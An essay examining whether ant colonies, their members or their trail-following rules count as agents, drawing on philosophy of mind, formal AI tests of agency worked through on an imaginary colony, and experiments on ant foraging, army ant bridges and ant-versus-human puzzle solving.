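Eric Schwitzgebel defends the claim in the title of his 2015 paper, *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialists hold that consciousness depends on how physical things are organised. Schwitzgebel asks them to imagine aliens that resemble woolly mammoths and behave much like people, but whose heads contain ten million insects in place of neurons. Each insect has little intelligence, and together they produce all the alien's intelligent behaviour through their interactions. He argues that denying the alien consciousness because of what its brain contains would be prejudice.

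The United States also consists of many parts that exchange enormous amounts of information. It monitors itself and responds to threats and opportunities. Schwitzgebel concludes that materialists have no good reason to think that the alien is conscious but the country is not. One can avoid his conclusion by rejecting materialism or by finding a relevant difference between the alien and the country.

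People would believe that the alien made of insects has experiences because it could hold a conversation and describe its plans. An ant colony is also made of insects, but it does nothing comparable. The thought experiment therefore removes one reason for denying that a colony is conscious without giving much reason to believe that it is. Luke Roelofs is among the philosophers who have addressed the question directly, in a 2026 collection on collective minds from Fonseca and Cichoski.

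List's argument against group consciousness relies on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how strongly a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. A firm's employees communicate by talking and writing, so they are far more loosely connected than the neurons in each of their heads. Under the theory, only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious, so the employees would be conscious and the firm would not. List infers that group agents lack the moral standing that people have for their own sake, though a society may still find it useful to give them legal rights.

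The same reasoning would favour ants over their colony if an ant's brain is more integrated than the colony. That seems likely, but nobody can calculate the theory's measure of integration for a whole brain, let alone for a colony. The rule about overlapping systems also implies, strangely, that if a colony slowly became more integrated than its ants, every ant would lose its experiences at the moment the colony overtook them, even if nothing had changed inside any ant's head.

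Protocols are weaker candidates than groups. An abstract rule doesn't change, so it cannot feel anything. When rain washes away an active ant trail, a self-sustaining process ends, but it is hard to say that anything suffers except perhaps the ants that go hungry.

There is better evidence that the members have experiences than that the group or the protocol does. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, launched by a group of scientists and philosophers in 2024, holds that there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. If moral standing depends on experience, a fish in a shoal or an ant on a trail has a stronger claim to it than the shoal or the trail does. This would be true even if the group or the protocol turned out to be the agent and the members were called its substrate.

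## Whether calling a system an agent explains anything

Sceptics doubt that we learn anything about a system by calling it an agent. If they are right, it doesn't matter which part of a collective is the agent.

### The sceptics' case

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity explains nothing by itself, because goal-directed behaviour is what needs explaining. They are responding to biologists and philosophers who think that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has such a capacity, and that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it.

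When a wound heals, signalling molecules guide a sequence in which the blood clots, the tissue becomes inflamed, cells multiply and new skin covers the gap. Natural selection has tuned the feedback in this sequence to help the animal survive and reproduce. Adding that the animal "pursues the goal of healing" does not help predict which wounds will fail to heal. An experimenter can test the role of a signalling molecule by removing it and seeing whether the wound still closes, but cannot remove agency to test its role in the same way.

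Behaviour alone also leaves a system's goal uncertain. If a stem cell fails to specialise and dies, an observer could say it was trying to specialise or trying to die. Multicellular organisms reach death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, yet nobody thinks death is their goal. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that, outside the psychology of humans and perhaps a few other animals, an organism's "goals" are just the outcomes that selection has favoured.

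Some insects lay their eggs on glass panes or car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. They seem to be pursuing a goal that works against reproduction. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that the insects have an egg-laying mechanism only because it worked in the past, when the cues they rely on were better signs of water.

Death is a good objection to any definition that requires only that a system reach an end state from many starting points. It is a weaker objection to the cybernetic definition, which requires the system to correct departures from its goal, because an animal that recovers from an illness has moved away from death and does not try to reverse the recovery.

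DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that a whole organism can cause what its parts do. Testing this would require changing the whole while leaving the parts alone, which is impossible. Experimenters can only change a particular part or property, such as a nerve cell's voltage. The voltage opens and closes ion channels, and the channels affect the voltage. A property of the cell therefore influences its proteins, but through an ordinary mechanism, and calling the voltage an agent would add nothing to the explanation. Likewise, a bird flies differently in a flock because it responds to its neighbours, so calling the flock an agent is at best an optional redescription.

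DiFrisco and Gawne use psychology to explain why the idea of agency is tempting. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and most viewers saw the shapes chasing or helping one another. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that this bias does not prove that organisms lack agency. DiFrisco has since told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life.

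They also reject the argument that agency must come in degrees because evolution is gradual. Flight evolved gradually too, but it would not help to say the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little. Intermediate cases are still possible, since a gliding animal does part of what a flying one does. Anyone who puts bacteria and people on one continuum of agency has to show that bacteria do part of what people do.

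### Agency as something to explain

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He says they treat agency as an alternative to mechanistic explanation, when it is a phenomenon that mechanisms produce. Photosynthesis consists of light absorption, electron transfers and other chemical steps, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis is unreal or that biologists should drop the word.

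Ball adds that adaptation alone predicts very little. It explains why foxes chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will give chase or which way the hare will turn. Those depend on hunger, tiredness, terrain and past experience. He wants a theory of agency to explain how organisms in general combine such information and settle conflicts between goals.

Part of this reply does not apply to DiFrisco and Gawne, who do not rely on adaptation alone and expect mechanisms to explain the details of the chase. Ball concedes that some writers have claimed too much for agency, and he agrees that a whole's influences on its parts are mechanistic. The remaining disagreement is about whether foxes and single cells have enough in common to justify a general theory. Photosynthesis has measurable inputs and products, but Ball offers no comparable measure of agency. Watson's measure of how far a whole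 resolves conflicts between its parts comes closer.

A history of selection can explain why flatworms restore a body plan at all, but not why the two-headed flatworms restore two heads while their one-headed clones restore one. A sceptic can describe the difference in the worms' current states as a mechanism without using the word "goal", and the experiments would not prove the sceptic wrong. But the sceptic still needs a term for whatever determines the form the tissue returns to, and "goal" in the minimal sense is such a term.

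### Whether the agency view leads to discoveries

Levin instead argues that thinking of tissues as agents suggests experiments that nobody would otherwise try. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) point out that one can always give a molecular explanation after a discovery, but they care more about which way of thinking led to it. They say that researchers found the abilities of regenerating tissues by applying ideas from the study of minds, and that knowing the genes and proteins involved had not been enough.

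They accept that judging whether a research programme is fruitful takes decades, so they use a quicker sign, Levin's earlier standard of how much control is gained for the effort. In one of their examples, a stimulus during the first 24 hours led a frog to regrow a leg over a year and a half.

Efficiency alone does not show agency, since a car is also easy to steer. The frog's leg is better evidence to the extent that the tissue would also correct errors while growing a normal leg.

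An idea can also lead to discoveries without being true. Johannes Kepler was looking for musical harmonies in the motions of the planets when he found the law that relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. Astronomers kept the law but not the harmonies, and biologists could likewise keep what Levin's laboratory has found about voltage and body plans without accepting that tissues have minds.

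Levin and Resnik meet part of the demand for testability, because an experiment that disturbs a system can support or rule out a particular ability. By their standard, a thermostat has some agency and a piece of granite has none. But these experiments test specific abilities, such as keeping a rewritten body plan, and a mechanist can predict the same result by saying that the tissue has two stable electrical states. To show that the agency view is better, its supporters would need a record of successful predictions that mechanists had not made, along with a count of the predictions that failed.

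### Having a goal and being useful to describe by one

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish the question of whether a system is a candidate for having goals from the question of whether an explanation that mentions goals is useful. Participants in the dispute tend to treat these as the same question.

For the first question, they imagine moving the system to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could keep itself going and reproduce. A human gene fails because the cell's machinery can copy it only as part of a longer stretch of DNA. Some *retrotransposons* pass because they are stretches of DNA that encode the proteins needed to copy them to other places in the genome. Most organs fail because a surgeon would have to reconnect them. A honeybee colony passes, as beekeepers show when they move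 a hive.

The trail rule does badly on this test. The genes that help pass it on are not candidates for having goals, and a scent trail evaporates without ants. The running protocol passes only if someone moves the ants, queen and brood with it, which amounts to moving the colony.

Bourrat and Barron think talk of goals can be useful even when the system has none. "The heart is for pumping blood" is a good short explanation, although the heart is a poor candidate for having goals. Such shorthand can also suggest hypotheses, but it can mislead, as when biologists thought worker bees existed to serve the queen and overlooked how far the workers collectively control her. By the same reasoning, "the trail rule seeks food" might be useful shorthand even if the rule is not an agent.

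### Dennett's stances

Dennett combined the two questions by making usefulness the test of whether a system has goals. He distinguished three strategies of prediction. Someone taking the *physical stance* uses physical laws to predict that a dropped stone will fall. Someone taking the *design stance* predicts that an alarm clock will ring at the set time because it was built to. Someone taking the *intentional stance* predicts that a chess program will take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules.

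The intentional stance helps a great deal in predicting a chess program's next move, because working out the move from the electrical currents in the computer would be hopeless in practice. We could also take the stance toward a lectern and say that it wants to stay where it is, but Dennett objected that this predicts nothing we did not already know.

One worry is that agency only reflects the observer's limitations. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every particle's movement and so would never need the intentional stance. A person who wants to buy shares can phone a broker, write a letter or send a message, and the particles move differently in each case. He argued that the Martians could predict each movement but would not see that all of them lead to the same purchase.

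The reply suits biological cases in which a system can reach the same result by several routes. It doesn't depend on the observer's ignorance, because it is a fact that the other routes would have led to the same result. But it doesn't require an inner purpose either. A sceptic can accept that a colony would reach the same food by different paths and attribute this to feedback.

Levin and Dennett wrote in *Cognition All the Way Down* (2020) that cells and tissues are agents with agendas. In a passage that Ball quotes, they say that agents "need not be conscious, need not understand, need not have minds", but must be able to use information to perform tasks. As Bourrat and Barron note, the essay sometimes sounds as if agency were a real feature of living things and not only a useful way to describe them, which is surprising from Dennett.

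### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that deciding whether a system is an agent requires first making certain choices. They work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They expand Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency to four by separating having a goal from adapting to inputs in pursuit of it.

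Whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice. The boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick could include or exclude the stick. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which causes one includes in the model. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, unless one adopts a principle that excludes trivial goals. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if adapting means any change in output, but not if it means changing the rule. Abel and colleagues call a complete set of these choices a *reference frame*.

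They describe the choices as arbitrary, but dependence on a frame does not make every frame equally good. Speed also depends on a frame. A seated passenger is motionless relative to the train and moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Someone pouring coffee should use the train, and someone working out the arrival time should use the track. Once the frame is fixed, there is a correct answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

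Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, that they do not formally define a frame, and that it is unclear how to choose one. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the argument's first step because they think an organism makes its own boundary. This view limits the reasonable choices for a bacterium, but it helps less with an ant trail, where some of what guides the ants is on the ground.

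### One colony under three descriptions

In the essay on the phylogeny of agents, an economist sees an ant colony as a market. A biologist sees it as a superorganism that keeps its internal conditions steady and works to survive and reproduce. A cognitive scientist sees it as an information processor, with a memory in its pattern of trails and attention in how it distributes its workers. The essay suggests that each field developed its description because it was useful for a particular kind of prediction.

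One reader objected in a comment that the ants behave the same way whatever an observer imagines. The reader compared the descriptions to an illusion in which a regular grid of dots seems to form clusters that are not in the picture. On this view, a description can suggest good questions but is neither true nor false. The reply was that the economist's mathematics can be used to make predictions, whereas the clusters cannot.

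The reader is right that the description does not affect the ants. But a gas also behaves the same whether we describe its temperature or the motion of its molecules, and both descriptions can be true. A better complaint is that the essay gives no case in which the three descriptions of the colony predict different things. For example, if "memory" means more than scent on the ground, then after rain washes away a trail, the colony should return to a good site sooner than it would find a new one. The market description does not by itself imply this, so testing it would give some reason to prefer one description to the other.

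### A simple colony to test

AI researchers have turned ideas like Dennett's into formal tests of agency. An imaginary ant colony shows what these tests measure and how much their results depend on the frame.

Suppose ten ants a minute reach a fork in a path, with food at the end of one branch. Each ant takes the branch with the stronger scent nine times out of ten. It adds one unit of scent to its branch only if it finds food. The scent on each branch halves every ten minutes. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that walking takes no time.

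If the food has long been on the left, nine ants a minute mark the left branch. About 7% of the scent evaporates each minute, so the scent settles at 130 units, where evaporation removes nine units a minute. If an experimenter then moves the food to the right, the scent on the left falls to 65 units after ten minutes and about 32 after twenty. Meanwhile, one ant a minute still goes right, finds the food and marks that branch. After about 33 minutes both branches have 13 units, and from then on most of the ants go right.

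When the colony is the candidate agent, the frame covers all the ants and their scent marks, and the action is the branch most ants use an hour after any change. When the protocol is the candidate, the frame covers only the trail rule at the fork. Its input is which branch smells stronger, and its action is the direction one ant turns.

### Comparing an agent model with a device model

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into a comparison between two kinds of model. A *device* model lists what the system does for each input. An *agent* model gives a goal and predicts that the system will do whatever serves it. If *x* is the observed behaviour, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

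*P*(agent | *x*) = *P*(*x* | agent) *P*(agent) / [*P*(*x* | agent) *P*(agent) + *P*(*x* | device) *P*(device)].

Suppose an experimenter rebuilds the paths beyond the fork eight times, moving the food, shade, warmth and water each time, and the colony always ends up on the food side. A device model is a list of which of the two branches the colony takes in each layout. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible lists, and only one fits the results. If all the lists are equally likely, *P*(*x* | device) is 1/256. If the colony's possible goals are those four resources, all equally likely, and only food fits all eight results, *P*(*x* | agent) is 1/4. If the two models start at even odds, the probability that the colony is an agent is then 64/65, or about 98%.

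The result is different for the trail rule. It has only two possible inputs, left stronger and right stronger, so there are four possible lists: always left, always right, toward the stronger scent and toward the weaker. Four goals, to be on the left, on the right, in strong scent or in weak scent, make exactly the same predictions as these four lists, so the probability stays at 50% however many turns one observes. An agent model has an advantage only when one goal replaces a long list.

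The colony's high score also depends on which device models one considers likely. "Use the side with food" is a short rule that mentions no goal. If that rule alone gets half of the probability assigned to devices, *P*(*x* | device) rises to just over 1/2, and the probability that the colony is an agent falls to about 33%, even though the ants' behavior hasn't changed.

### Changing the effects of an action

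*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal test for agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its *policy*, its way of choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. To apply the test, one draws a causal model of the variables, changes how the action affects the outcome, and checks whether the policy changes.

In one example, someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

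The experimenter can change the effects of the ants' actions by moving the food, or by using an apparatus that transfers every new scent mark from the food branch to the empty branch. While the apparatus runs, the empty branch always smells stronger, so nine out of ten ants go there.

| Candidate | Does its policy change when the food moves? | Does its policy change when the marks land on the wrong branch? |
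|---|---|---|
| Colony, with the scent as part of it | Yes, after about 33 minutes | No |
| Colony, with the scent as an outside input | No | No |
| Trail rule | No | No |
| Trail rule and natural selection | No, because following scent still works | Yes, over generations |

Whether the colony passes the test depends on whether the scent is treated as part of the colony or as an input to it. If the scent is part of the colony, moving the food changes how the colony distributes its ants. If it is an input, the colony responds to any given scent exactly as before, and its policy is just the trail rule. Abel and colleagues quote Kenton and colleagues' statement that discovering an agent is relative to the choice of variables.

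A fixed trail rule fails this test by itself, but an agent made up of the rule and a process that changes it can pass. Suppose some colonies have the opposite rule, so their ants avoid the stronger scent. With the apparatus running, nine out of ten of those ants would reach the food, so the opposite rule would spread if the apparatus stayed in place for many generations. Learning could also change the rule within one colony's lifetime, if ants stopped following a scent that had repeatedly led them to no food.

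### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. They ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* actions, the score in bits is the largest value, over all settings of β, of the average of

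log₂ π_β(*a* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*).

Here *a* is the action the system takes in situation *s*, and π_β(*a* | *s*) is the probability that an imperfect pursuer of the goal would take it. This probability is proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is how well the action is expected to serve the goal. When β is 0, the pursuer chooses at random, and as β rises, it chooses the best action more reliably.

The colony is always on the food side an hour after a change. A model with food as the goal and a very high β predicts this perfectly, so the score is log₂ 1 − log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two branches.

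Under the trail rule, an ant turns toward the stronger scent nine times out of ten. If the goal is strong scent, the best β gives that turn a probability of 0.9, and the score is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 1, or about 0.53 bits. If the goal is food, the score is the same as long as the scent usually leads to food, because an ant that knows only the scent can do no better than follow it.

The experimenter can separate the two goals by wiping the fork before each ant arrives and putting scent on a branch chosen by coin toss. The ants still follow the scent, so their score for scent stays at 0.53. Their score for food drops to zero because the scent no longer carries information about food. The colony's score for food also drops to zero, so it depended on the scent marks as well as on the ants.

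Unlike Kenton and colleagues' test, this measure gives a fixed rule a positive score even when no learning or selection is involved. It can also give a high score for a trivial goal. An ant that always turned left would score a full bit for the goal of turning left, much like the broken thermostat. The score is informative only if researchers first restrict the goals to consequences that matter for the question, such as getting food.

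The colony scores higher than the trail rule on this measure and on the comparison of models, and only the colony passes the causal test when the food moves. But the colony's frame covers many ants and their scent marks over a whole hour, while the rule's frame covers one turn. The running protocol includes the same ants and marks over the same hour, so it has the same inputs and outputs as the colony and gets the same result on every test.

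## Animal experiments that separate members, group and protocol

Formal tests cannot distinguish a colony from its running protocol, but in animal experiments researchers can change either the members or the rules while keeping the other fixed. They can also alter the task and see what adapts. A *substitution test* combines these changes. It is most relevant to the protocol argument, according to which a collective keeps its competency when its members are replaced but not when its rules change.

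### What each view predicts

| Change | If competency comes from the members | If the group is the agent | If the protocol is the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New members, same rules | Performance follows the new members' abilities | The goal survives if replacement is gradual | The goal survives even if replacement is sudden |
| Same members, new rules | Performance stays about the same | The group keeps its goal but may pursue it better or worse | The goal or the competency changes with the rules |
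| New task | Members adjust by learning or deciding individually | The group adjusts, perhaps by changing its own rules | The process adjusts only as far as its rules allow |

Sceptics expect mechanisms to explain any of these results. The autonomy account predicts little about performance, because it is mainly about whether an adjustment helps the colony maintain itself.

Members' abilities do sometimes matter. *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* (Gordon, 2015) describes an experiment by E. O. Wilson on a laboratory colony of leafcutter ants. The ants that cut hard vegetation had heads 2.2 mm wide on average. When Wilson gave leaves to groups of ants of a single size, those with heads of 1.1 mm or 3.1 mm cut more slowly than those with heads of 2.2 mm. Gordon adds that nobody knows whether slower cutting would affect how well a colony reproduces.

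### Two branches to the same food

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) connected a nest to food by a bridge with two branches. When one branch was twice as long as the other, most traffic usually ended up on the short one. When the branches were equally long, colonies still tended to settle on one of them, but which one varied from trial to trial.

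Deneubourg, Goss and their colleagues described an ant's choice at a fork with a formula. If *A* ants have already crossed one branch and *B* ants the other, the probability that the next ant takes the first branch is

*P* = (*k* + *A*)ⁿ / [(*k* + *A*)ⁿ + (*k* + *B*)ⁿ].

The number *k* represents the attraction of an unmarked branch, so when *k* is large it takes many marks to sway an ant. The exponent *n* determines how sharply ants respond to a difference between the branches. The best fit to the experiments was about *k* = 20 and *n* = 2.

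Suppose the short branch takes one minute to cross and the long one takes two. Ten ants leave the nest together, five on each branch. After a minute, the five on the short branch reach the food. When they start for home, the short branch has five marks at the food end and the long branch has none. The probability that an ant returns by the short branch is therefore 25²/(25² + 20²), or 61%. The short branch has this advantage only because ants finish crossing it sooner, and no ant has compared the two lengths.

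This small advantage then grows. Once 80 ants have crossed the short branch and 20 the long one, the next ant takes the short branch with probability 100²/(100² + 40²), or 86%. That is more than the 80% of earlier ants that took it, so the short branch's share of the traffic rises. If *n* were 1, the probability would be 100/140, or 71%, and the share would fall. A colony of the same ants with this weaker response would usually keep using both branches when they were equally long. Changing one number in the rule would therefore change what the colony can do, as expected from the protocol argument, though this is a calculation and not an experiment on ants.

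The formula describes an ant's choice at a fork, whereas Perna and colleagues' rule for the same species describes the angle at which she turns toward the stronger scent. Anyone who says that the protocol is the agent has to decide whether these are two protocols or two descriptions of one.

### A shortcut that opens too late

The same response that lets an Argentine ant colony choose the short branch can also keep it on the long one. In another version of the experiment, the colony had only the long branch for the first half hour. When the experimenters added the short branch, ants used it only occasionally, and most of the traffic stayed on the long branch.

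This follows from the formula. If 200 ants have crossed the long branch before the short one opens, the next ant takes the short branch with probability 20²/(20² + 220²), which is 0.8%, or about one in 122. Of the next 122 ants, on average one will mark the short branch and 121 will mark the long one, which lowers the probability to about 0.4%. Evaporation doesn't correct this quickly, because the long branch also leads to food and the ants keep renewing its scent.

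Black garden ants can avoid this trap by making U-turns. An ant that remembers roughly where she is going can detect that a long branch is taking her the wrong way and turn back. Suppose 60% of the ants that enter the long branch turn back and take the short one. Of every 100 ants, about 60 then cross the short branch and 40 cross the long one. If we ignore the marks that ants leave before they turn, the short branch gains at least 20 more marks than the long one for every 100 ants, so it will overtake a 200-mark lead before 1,000 ants have passed.

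In *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path* (1992), Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss compared several possible reasons why black garden ants find the shorter of two paths. They found that U-turns contributed much more than marking the trail in both directions. The proportion of ants that turned back depended on the length and shape of the path and on the strength of the trail.

The two species differ in more than whether ants turn back when heading the wrong way, so comparing them can't show that this rule alone lets a colony respond to a late shortcut. In *Spatial organisation in the Argentine ant Iridomyrmex humilis Mayr*, Aron and Pasteels (1989) found that Argentine ants exploring new ground lay scent on the way out and on the way back, with longer and more frequent marks on the return. Black garden ants lay less scent where it has already built up. An experimenter could isolate the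 effect of U-turns by using one species and a gate that stops ants from turning back on the long branch in only some trials.

An ant also needs some memory of direction to follow the U-turn rule, so members that lack this memory could not follow it in place of black garden ants. The protocol argument's assumption that members are interchangeable therefore holds only among animals that can carry out the protocol.

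### Harvester colonies that outlast their workers

Red harvester ants provide a natural experiment in replacing members. A colony lives for 20 to 30 years with a single queen, but its workers live only about a year. If a colony's way of foraging lasts for many years, it cannot depend on particular workers.

Harvester ants get their water from the fats in the seeds they eat, and they lose water while searching for seeds in the sun. Staying in the nest on a dry day saves water but means collecting less food. A forager decides whether to leave partly by how often she meets ants returning with seeds. The air just inside the nest entrance stays equally humid all day, so she can learn that the day is dry only by going outside.

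Gordon, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss*, counted the ants crossing an imaginary line near each nest in 30 seconds. They repeated the counts on 7 to 11 days in August, in five of the years from 2016 to 2021. Of 93 colonies they observed in at least two years, 35 (38%) consistently reduced their foraging on dry days, by at least 20% in most of the years observed. Another 22 colonies did so in fewer than a third of their years or never.

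The 38% figure is weaker evidence of lasting differences than it appears. If every colony had a 50% chance of reducing its foraging this much in any year, regardless of other years, about 35% of the colonies would count as consistent by luck. If the chance were 40%, about 23% would. Gordon and colleagues also found that the consistent colonies responded more strongly to dry weather than the others, but they had used the same counts to sort the colonies. Their statistical model provides better evidence, because in it the response to humidity differed between colonies even within each group (*p* = 0.037).

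The resemblance between parent and daughter colonies is more informative, because they have different nests and queens. Gordon and her colleagues had followed a population of about 300 colonies since 1985, and they used DNA to match parent colonies with the colonies their queens' daughters had founded. Gordon reports that daughter colonies resembled their parents in how they regulated foraging, especially in which days they reduced it. Young queens fly far from home before founding a colony, so the workers of the two colonies never meet and cannot learn from one another.

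Natural selection appears to favour some of these habits. Colonies that foraged less in hot, dry weather had more daughter colonies and were no more likely to starve, since a colony stores food for many months. In *Evolution shapes new rules for ant behavior* (2013), Gordon describes what is evolving as "simple rules for how ants participate in a network", which makes this an example of a copied rule.

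But the daughters may inherit a physical trait rather than a rule. Gordon and colleagues report that workers from colonies that forage less on dry days tolerate water loss less well than workers from other colonies, perhaps because their outer coating is less waterproof. Suppose foragers in every colony follow the same rule and stay in once they have lost a tenth of their water. Colonies whose ants dry out faster would then forage less on dry days. This difference between colonies would come from their members' bodies.

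Moving brood between colonies could help separate these explanations. If workers raised in a foreign nest foraged like their nestmates, the difference would depend on something in the colony, such as how often ants meet, and not on what each worker inherits. If they foraged like their sisters in their original nest, researchers could then test whether waterproofing or the brain's response to dryness caused the difference.

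### Changing how foragers respond

Friedman, Pilko and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Dopamine in the Collective Regulation of Foraging*, tried to change how colony members respond without replacing the members. They fed dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, to some foragers in nine harvester ant colonies. Treated ants made 20.5% more foraging trips than untreated nestmates in 2016, and 10.3% more in 2017. Ants given a drug intended to reduce dopamine made 19.1% fewer trips.

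The colonies that were naturally most sensitive to dry air also responded most to dopamine. This suggests that the ants' brains differ between colonies, though there were only nine colonies. A colony's response in 2016 did not predict its response in 2017, so the experiment does not show that responsiveness to dopamine is a lasting trait of a colony.

These results support the claim that changing members' responses changes their behaviour, but they don't show a change in the colony's regulation. The treated and untreated ants lived in the same colonies, and the researchers compared individuals. They counted trips but didn't measure how each ant responded to meeting returning foragers. Dopamine could have made the ants more active in general without changing that response. A closer test of the protocol argument would treat most of a colony's foragers, then vary the rate at which ants return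 with seeds and see whether the whole colony responds more steeply.

### Bridges made of ants

Army ants cross gaps in their trails by linking their bodies into a bridge that other ants walk over. A longer bridge allows a shorter trail, but the ants in the bridge cannot carry food. According to Quanta Magazine, a marching colony may maintain 40 to 50 bridges at once.

Reid, Lutz and colleagues (2015) placed an apparatus with a V-shaped gap in the trails of wild colonies (*Army ants dynamically adjust living bridges in response to a cost–benefit trade-off*). The ants first built a bridge near the point of the V, where the gap was narrow but the detour was long. The bridge then moved toward the open end, which shortened the trail, but it usually stopped before reaching the most direct route. Its final position depended on the amount of traffic and the size of the detour.

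Invented numbers show why stopping early can pay. Suppose 100 ants share a 50 cm stretch of trail. A bridge that shortens the trail by *d* cm uses *d*²/4 of them, because a longer bridge must also be wider. The rest are spread along the trail at a density of

(100 − *d*²/4)/(50 − *d*) ants per centimetre.

If all the ants walk at the same speed, more food reaches the nest each minute when the density is higher. The density is 2.00 with no bridge, 2.09 with a bridge that saves 4 cm, and 2.00 again with one that saves 8 cm. With 200 ants, the best bridge saves about 9 cm, so a longer bridge is worthwhile on a busy trail.

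Reid and colleagues built a model of this kind to find the bridge position with the highest foraging rate. Its results qualitatively matched how the real bridges moved. No ant had information about the overall benefits or drawbacks. Studies of individual ants suggest a much simpler rule, in which an ant stays in the bridge until the traffic over her drops below a threshold.

In *Hysteresis stabilizes dynamic control of self-assembled army ant constructions*, experimenters changed the width of the gap under existing bridges. The ants adjusted, and bridges could grow to 3 cm in 15 minutes. This is better evidence that the colony has a goal than a bridge stopping near the best position, which is not enough by itself because a marble also stops at the bottom of a bowl. For a given gap width, a bridge contained more ants if the gap had recently widened than if it had recently narrowed. This dependence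 on the past, called *hysteresis*, keeps the ants from rebuilding a bridge every time a leaf briefly moves.

As with the one-headed and two-headed flatworms, the rule alone is not enough to predict the result. Two colonies could follow the same rule at identical gaps and still have different bridges because their gaps had previously changed in different ways.

Distantly related ants might also follow the rule. *Independent evolution of a living bridge*, a 2026 report, describes bridges in *Aenictus*, an Old World army ant. Reid's experiments used *Eciton*, a New World genus. The *Aenictus* bridges crossed only small gaps and often fell apart, probably because their trails carry less traffic. Ants moved over them in a way consistent with the rule that *Eciton* ants seem to follow, but the data were too limited to test this. If later experiments confirm it, the two lineages will have evolved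 the same abstract rule independently.

Replacing the ants with robots would be an even more drastic change. According to the University of Sydney (2015), Reid suggested that studies of these ants could lead to simple control algorithms for robot swarms. A robot bridge that responded to traffic and detours as the ants' bridges do would show that the competency can survive a complete change of members. The robots would not share the ants' reason for building bridges, since they do not need the food at the end of the trail.

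### Ants and people in the same maze

Humans and ants can both move a large load together, so researchers can give them the same problem. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues used a version of the "piano movers" puzzle, in which solvers must turn an awkward object to fit it through narrow openings. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Ants vs. Humans*, the load was shaped like a T and had to pass through two slits connecting three chambers. The researchers scaled the maze and the load for ants and people, and for groups of different sizes.

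The ants worked alone, in groups of about seven, or in groups of about 80. The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in groups of 26. In some trials, the researchers told the human groups not to speak or gesture, and gave them surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. People held the load by handles with force meters, so they could still feel one another pull, much as ants do.

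Weizmann Institute of Science's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that individual people did much better than individual ants at moving a load to an exit. Groups of ants did better than single ants, and in some cases better than groups of people. Large groups of ants tended to keep the load moving in one direction for longer, which helped them avoid repeating a mistake. Groups of people who could communicate did about as well as their average member. Groups who could not communicate did worse than people working alone, and often pulled the load straight toward the exit, although the solution required moving it away first.

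Comparing the two kinds of human group tests the effect of changing the rules. Their members were presumably about equally good at the puzzle, but the groups' performance depended on how members could interact. Knowing how well each person did alone would not have been enough to predict this difference. The ants support the same conclusion, since a group of poor solvers can compete with a group of good ones.

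However, the restriction removed speech, gestures and facial expressions, so people lost information as well as a way of coordinating. A cleaner test would keep the amount of information equal and vary only how the group uses it. For example, two groups could both talk freely, but one would vote on each move while the other appointed a leader. If they still performed differently, the decision rule would be a better explanation than a lack of information.

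Group size also matters, as it does when termites build pillars. About 80 ants did better than about seven, although the ants in both groups presumably followed the same rules.

Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, explains the contrast between species differently. SciTechDaily quotes him as saying that ants in a nest are sisters with common interests, and that they cooperate far more than they compete. This may explain why ants evolved to coordinate well. It explains the difference between the human groups less well, because members who could talk were no more closely related than members who could not.

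### Members who know something the others do not

In other experiments with loads, particular members affected the group's progress. *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* describes ants carrying a silicone ring through a field of randomly placed cubes. In an interview with CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, Feinerman says that moving together helps ants roll a load past obstacles and toward the nest, but that they would get stuck in dead ends if they relied on this alone. He says that individual ants that know the way help to free the group.

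Replacing an informed ant with an uninformed one could therefore change the outcome even if both follow the same rule. A defender of the protocol view can count the ant's information as part of the state of the running process. But the group does better because one member knows something, so treating members only as the material that runs the protocol leaves out part of the explanation.

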